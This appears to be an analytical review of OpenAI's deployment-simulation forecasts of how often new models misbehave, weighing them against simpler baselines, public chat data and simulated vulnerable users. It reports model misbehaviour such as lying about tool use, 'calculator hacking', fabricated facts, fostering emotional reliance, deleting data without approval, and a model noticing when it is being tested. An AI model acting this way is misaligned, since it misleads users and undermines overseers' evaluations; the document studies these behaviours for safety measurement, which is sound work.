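Across 60 forecasts (20 for each of the three newer models), predicted and observed rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, equivalent to predicting 15 or 6.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the true figure is 10.

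These results look impressive until one compares them with the simplest alternative, which is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. Here are six of the 20 types for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Type of misbehaviour | Observed for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
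| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, but for fabricated facts, the old rate was a much better predictor. Over all 20 types of misbehaviour, the published rates give a median error of about 1.5 for both the simulation and the old rates, and correlations with the observed rates of 0.88 and 0.87 respectively. A high correlation is easy to get here because some types are over a hundred times as common as others, and these differences change little from one model to the next.

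The registered test found no overall gain over the previous rate either (p = 0.66). It scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count:

score = −[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

K is the number of flagged replies among N, p is the forecast rate, and a lower score is better. The simulation scored better than the previous rate for 11 of the 20 types of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. Common types dominate this average, and without fabricated facts the simulation's average would have been better. The result is also sensitive to small mistakes. The team first entered the previous rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, and correcting this raised the test's p-value from 0.20 to 0.66. Twenty types were too few to show that the simulation is better than the previous rate, but the test doesn't show that it is worse.

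Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better on large changes, where accuracy matters most. Its estimate was more accurate than the previous rate for eight of the 11 types whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the other nine. This is some evidence that the simulation detects large changes, but grouping the types by how much their rates changed puts the previous rate at a disadvantage, because it is by definition wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 for all 11. The types also can't be grouped this way before a release, when nobody knows which rates will change.

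### Predicting the direction of change

OpenAI's older safety tests use conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared how well these tests and the simulation predicted whether rates would rise or fall for the nine types of unsafe content the tests cover. For changes of at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the older tests 54%.

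The percentages come from 13 cases, of which the simulation got 12 right and the older tests seven. Three of the older tests' six mistakes were on extremism, where every model passed every prompt. The tests therefore showed no change, which the researchers counted as a wrong prediction. Without those three cases, the simulation got nine of ten right and the older tests seven. Only four of the 13 cases involve GPT-5.4, the model with blind forecasts. The simulation got all four right and the older tests two. The simulation's advantage is plausible, and a uniform sample of conversations can reveal changes that prompts every model already passes can't, but 13 cases are too few to establish how large the advantage is.

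The simulation is probably better at predicting whether a rate will rise or fall than at predicting the rate itself, because predicting the direction involves comparing two simulated rates, and errors common to both cancel out.

Fitting a curve to earlier models' results can also convert the older tests' figures into rates. The simulation's rates for GPT-5.4 were better than these for six of the nine types (p = 0.047). But the team doesn't count this result as confirmation, because it had to correct an error in the older tests' figures after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts the team registered before the release were not significantly better than either alternative.

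### Why some forecasts missed

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall from GPT-5.2's 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies to 1.7. It rose instead to 35.2, which is 21 times the predicted rate.

An error like this can have two sources. Users may have different conversations with the new model than with the old one, or the simulated environment may differ from the live one, for instance in how the browser works. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also reran GPT-5.4 on conversations that people had later had with GPT-5.4 itself. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

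forecast / observed = (forecast / rerun) × (rerun / observed)

The first ratio isolates the change in conversations, because both runs use the same model and simulated environment. The second isolates the environment, because the conversations are the same. The two errors can partly cancel each other out.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live service, and say they have since fixed it. The shift in conversations mattered less, perhaps because the models were released within months of one another and people used them in much the same way. The researchers warn that the shift may matter more for a model with very different abilities.

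Tोol use is harder to simulate than chat, because an unreleased model should not be able to delete real files during a test. For coding tasks, Williams and colleagues had another language model invent the tools' responses, and asked a third to tell simulated sessions from real ones. At first, the third model mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. Giving the tool simulator access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only versions of online services raised this to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

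Passing such a test doesn't guarantee that a simulation looks real to the model inside it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with a later model, describes a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. The judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 42.6% of the time. Yet GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated sessions, compared with 0.76% of the original sessions. The original sessions came from other models, so part of the gap may reflect differences between models, and OpenAI considers the judge's verdict more informative. The problem hardly arose in ordinary chats, where GPT-5.2 judged 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones to be tests, compared with nearly all conventional safety tests.

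The method also works only for behaviour common enough to appear in the sample. OpenAI puts the limit at about one case in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

### Public conversations

Only AI companies have recent private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether outsiders could use public ones. They used WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to have their chats published in return for free access to older OpenAI models. The team had each new model write the final reply in 100,000 of these chats.

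Predictions based on WildChat, a set of two-year-old conversations from volunteers, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. They also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would be right half the time. So these conversations still give a rough idea of how often a model misbehaves. Outside researchers usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which makes deception harder to detect. Without that reasoning, the average error for deception-related types of misbehaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

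The study did not include a third set of conversations with users invented by a language model, which would have shown how much accuracy is lost when the users are not real.

### When the measurement changes

A forecast can be checked only if the measurement stays the same. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) published forecasts for GPT-5.5 and called the method experimental, with "sometimes significant biases". Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) said the method had changed too much to validate those forecasts fairly.

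The published figures suggest that changing the simulation method can have a large effect on the forecast. The April forecast for GPT-5.5 was about 56 harassing replies per 100,000, and the July forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6. But when OpenAI simulated both models with the new method, it found no significant difference in harassment, so most of the drop probably comes from the method. Fraud surveys have the same problem when their questions change, and the usual remedy is to run the old and new versions side by side for a while.

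OpenAI informally checked one later forecast against its staff's actual use. Its simulation of coding work had predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unauthorized actions, such as deleting data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports that monitoring of staff use showed increases of similar size.

### What carries over to simulated populations

The study used messages that real people had typed for their own reasons, in their natural proportions, and replaced only the chatbot. The replacement was the same model that OpenAI was about to release, so the researchers didn't have to show that a stand-in resembled the original. Researchers running a fraud simulation do have to show this, because a language model takes the place of the victim. The study is therefore good evidence for using real inputs and registering forecasts, but it doesn't support using simulated people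 in place of real ones.

A phishing researcher could use almost the same design. The researcher would first rerun a past phishing field experiment by giving LLM agents the same emails, in inboxes rebuilt from that month's mail, and compare the agents' clicks with the recorded ones. The researcher would then register a forecast of the click rate for next month's emails before the organization sends them. The agents add nothing if this forecast is no more accurate than assuming last month's click rate will repeat.

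### From a bad reply to a harmed person

OpenAI's observed rates are per reply, and converting them to rates per person requires knowing how misbehaviour is spread among users. Replies that encourage emotional reliance occurred at a rate of 32.1 per 100,000. If every reply carried the same risk, someone who received 1,000 replies in a year would have a 27% chance of getting at least one of these. In practice, they probably go mostly to a much smaller group of users who talk to the chatbot about their feelings.

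Another reason for caution is that the forecast and the check use the same grader, so some of its errors cancel out when the two are compared. If the grader misses half of all unsafe replies, it halves both figures, and the forecast looks just as accurate.

Whether a reply does harm also depends on who reads it. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate the safety of chatbots' advice on health and money from 1 to 7. Professionals in those fields had invented client profiles with low, medium or high vulnerability. Without any information about the user, the model rated the advice at about 5 ("safe"). With the profile of a highly vulnerable user, it rated the same advice at about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). Adding up to five facts about the user to the question did not close the gap.

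Kempermann and colleagues did not validate the judge against human experts, and they caution against relying on the exact numbers. Nobody in the study acted on the advice being judged. But the direction of their result is plausible, because a diet tip that is fine for most people can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. A rate of unsafe replies that ignores the reader's circumstances can miss such cases, so it is not an upper limit on how often people come to harm.

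### Simulated vulnerable users

Testing a possibly harmful chatbot on people in a mental health crisis would be unethical, which makes simulated users attractive. In *SimAI*, Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) built such users from 516 published psychotherapy cases. One language model turns a patient's profile into a map of how thoughts, feelings and behaviour affect one another. For example, anxiety may lead to isolation, which makes the anxiety worse. A second model plays the patient, and its training rewards conversations from which the first model can reconstruct the map.

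This reward measures whether the simulated patient is faithful to the map. Li, Narang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not measure whether the map is faithful to a real patient. Thirty mental health professionals and trainees each interviewed the simulated patients and rated their authenticity at 4.60 out of 5 on average. These ratings measure plausibility, and on service tasks, simulated users who sounded human did not always produce the most accurate rates.

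The researchers then ran long conversations between 42 simulated users and three chatbots. GPT-4o had the highest risk score and Claude Opus 4.5 the lowest. The researchers caution that such safety estimates are "conditional on the clinical validity and behavioral coverage of the simulator". Even if the ranking is right, the experiment gives no harm rate, because 42 simulated users based on published cases are not a sample of the people who talk to chatbots, and nobody checked how those people would be affected.

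Real usage data offer a partial test of simulated users. OpenAI runs its own simulations of distressed users, which it makes deliberately difficult, and reports the share of safe replies in its system cards. Williams and colleagues give the rates of unsafe replies in real conversations for the same three subjects. The table puts both on the same scale, in unsafe replies per 100,000, with GPT-5.2 first and GPT-5.4 second:

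| Subject | With simulated users | In real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions and other mental health problems | 2,500, then 1,500 | 3.5, then 5.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 4,700, then 1,500 | 12.6, then 32.1 |
| Self-harm | 4,500, then 2,300 | 5.1, then 3.7 |

OpenAI warns that error rates from these simulations do not represent average use, and most real conversations have nothing to do with mental health. To convert the simulated rates into real-world rates, a researcher would need to know how many real conversations resemble the simulated ones.

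With simulated users, GPT-5.4 looked safer than GPT-5.2 on all three subjects. In real conversations, unsafe replies about self-harm did become rarer, but replies that encourage emotional reliance became two and a half times as common. Unsafe replies about mental health also rose, though this could be chance, since GPT-5.2's rate represents only about seven cases. The simulated users may not be the only cause of the mismatch. The graders may differ, OpenAI may have tested later versions of both models, and people may have started to discuss more personal matters with ChatGPT. Deployment simulation, which uses real conversations, also put the rate for emotional reliance far too low, at 10.6 per 100,000.

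Testing a simulator like SimAI properly would require conversations from vulnerable people who have agreed to share them. Researchers could give the simulator the first half of each conversation and compare its continuation with what the person actually wrote. They could also check whether chatbots make the same mistakes with the simulator as with the real person. These tests would only show how often a chatbot responds badly to someone in distress. Researchers would still have to follow the people themselves to find out how many got worse because of it.
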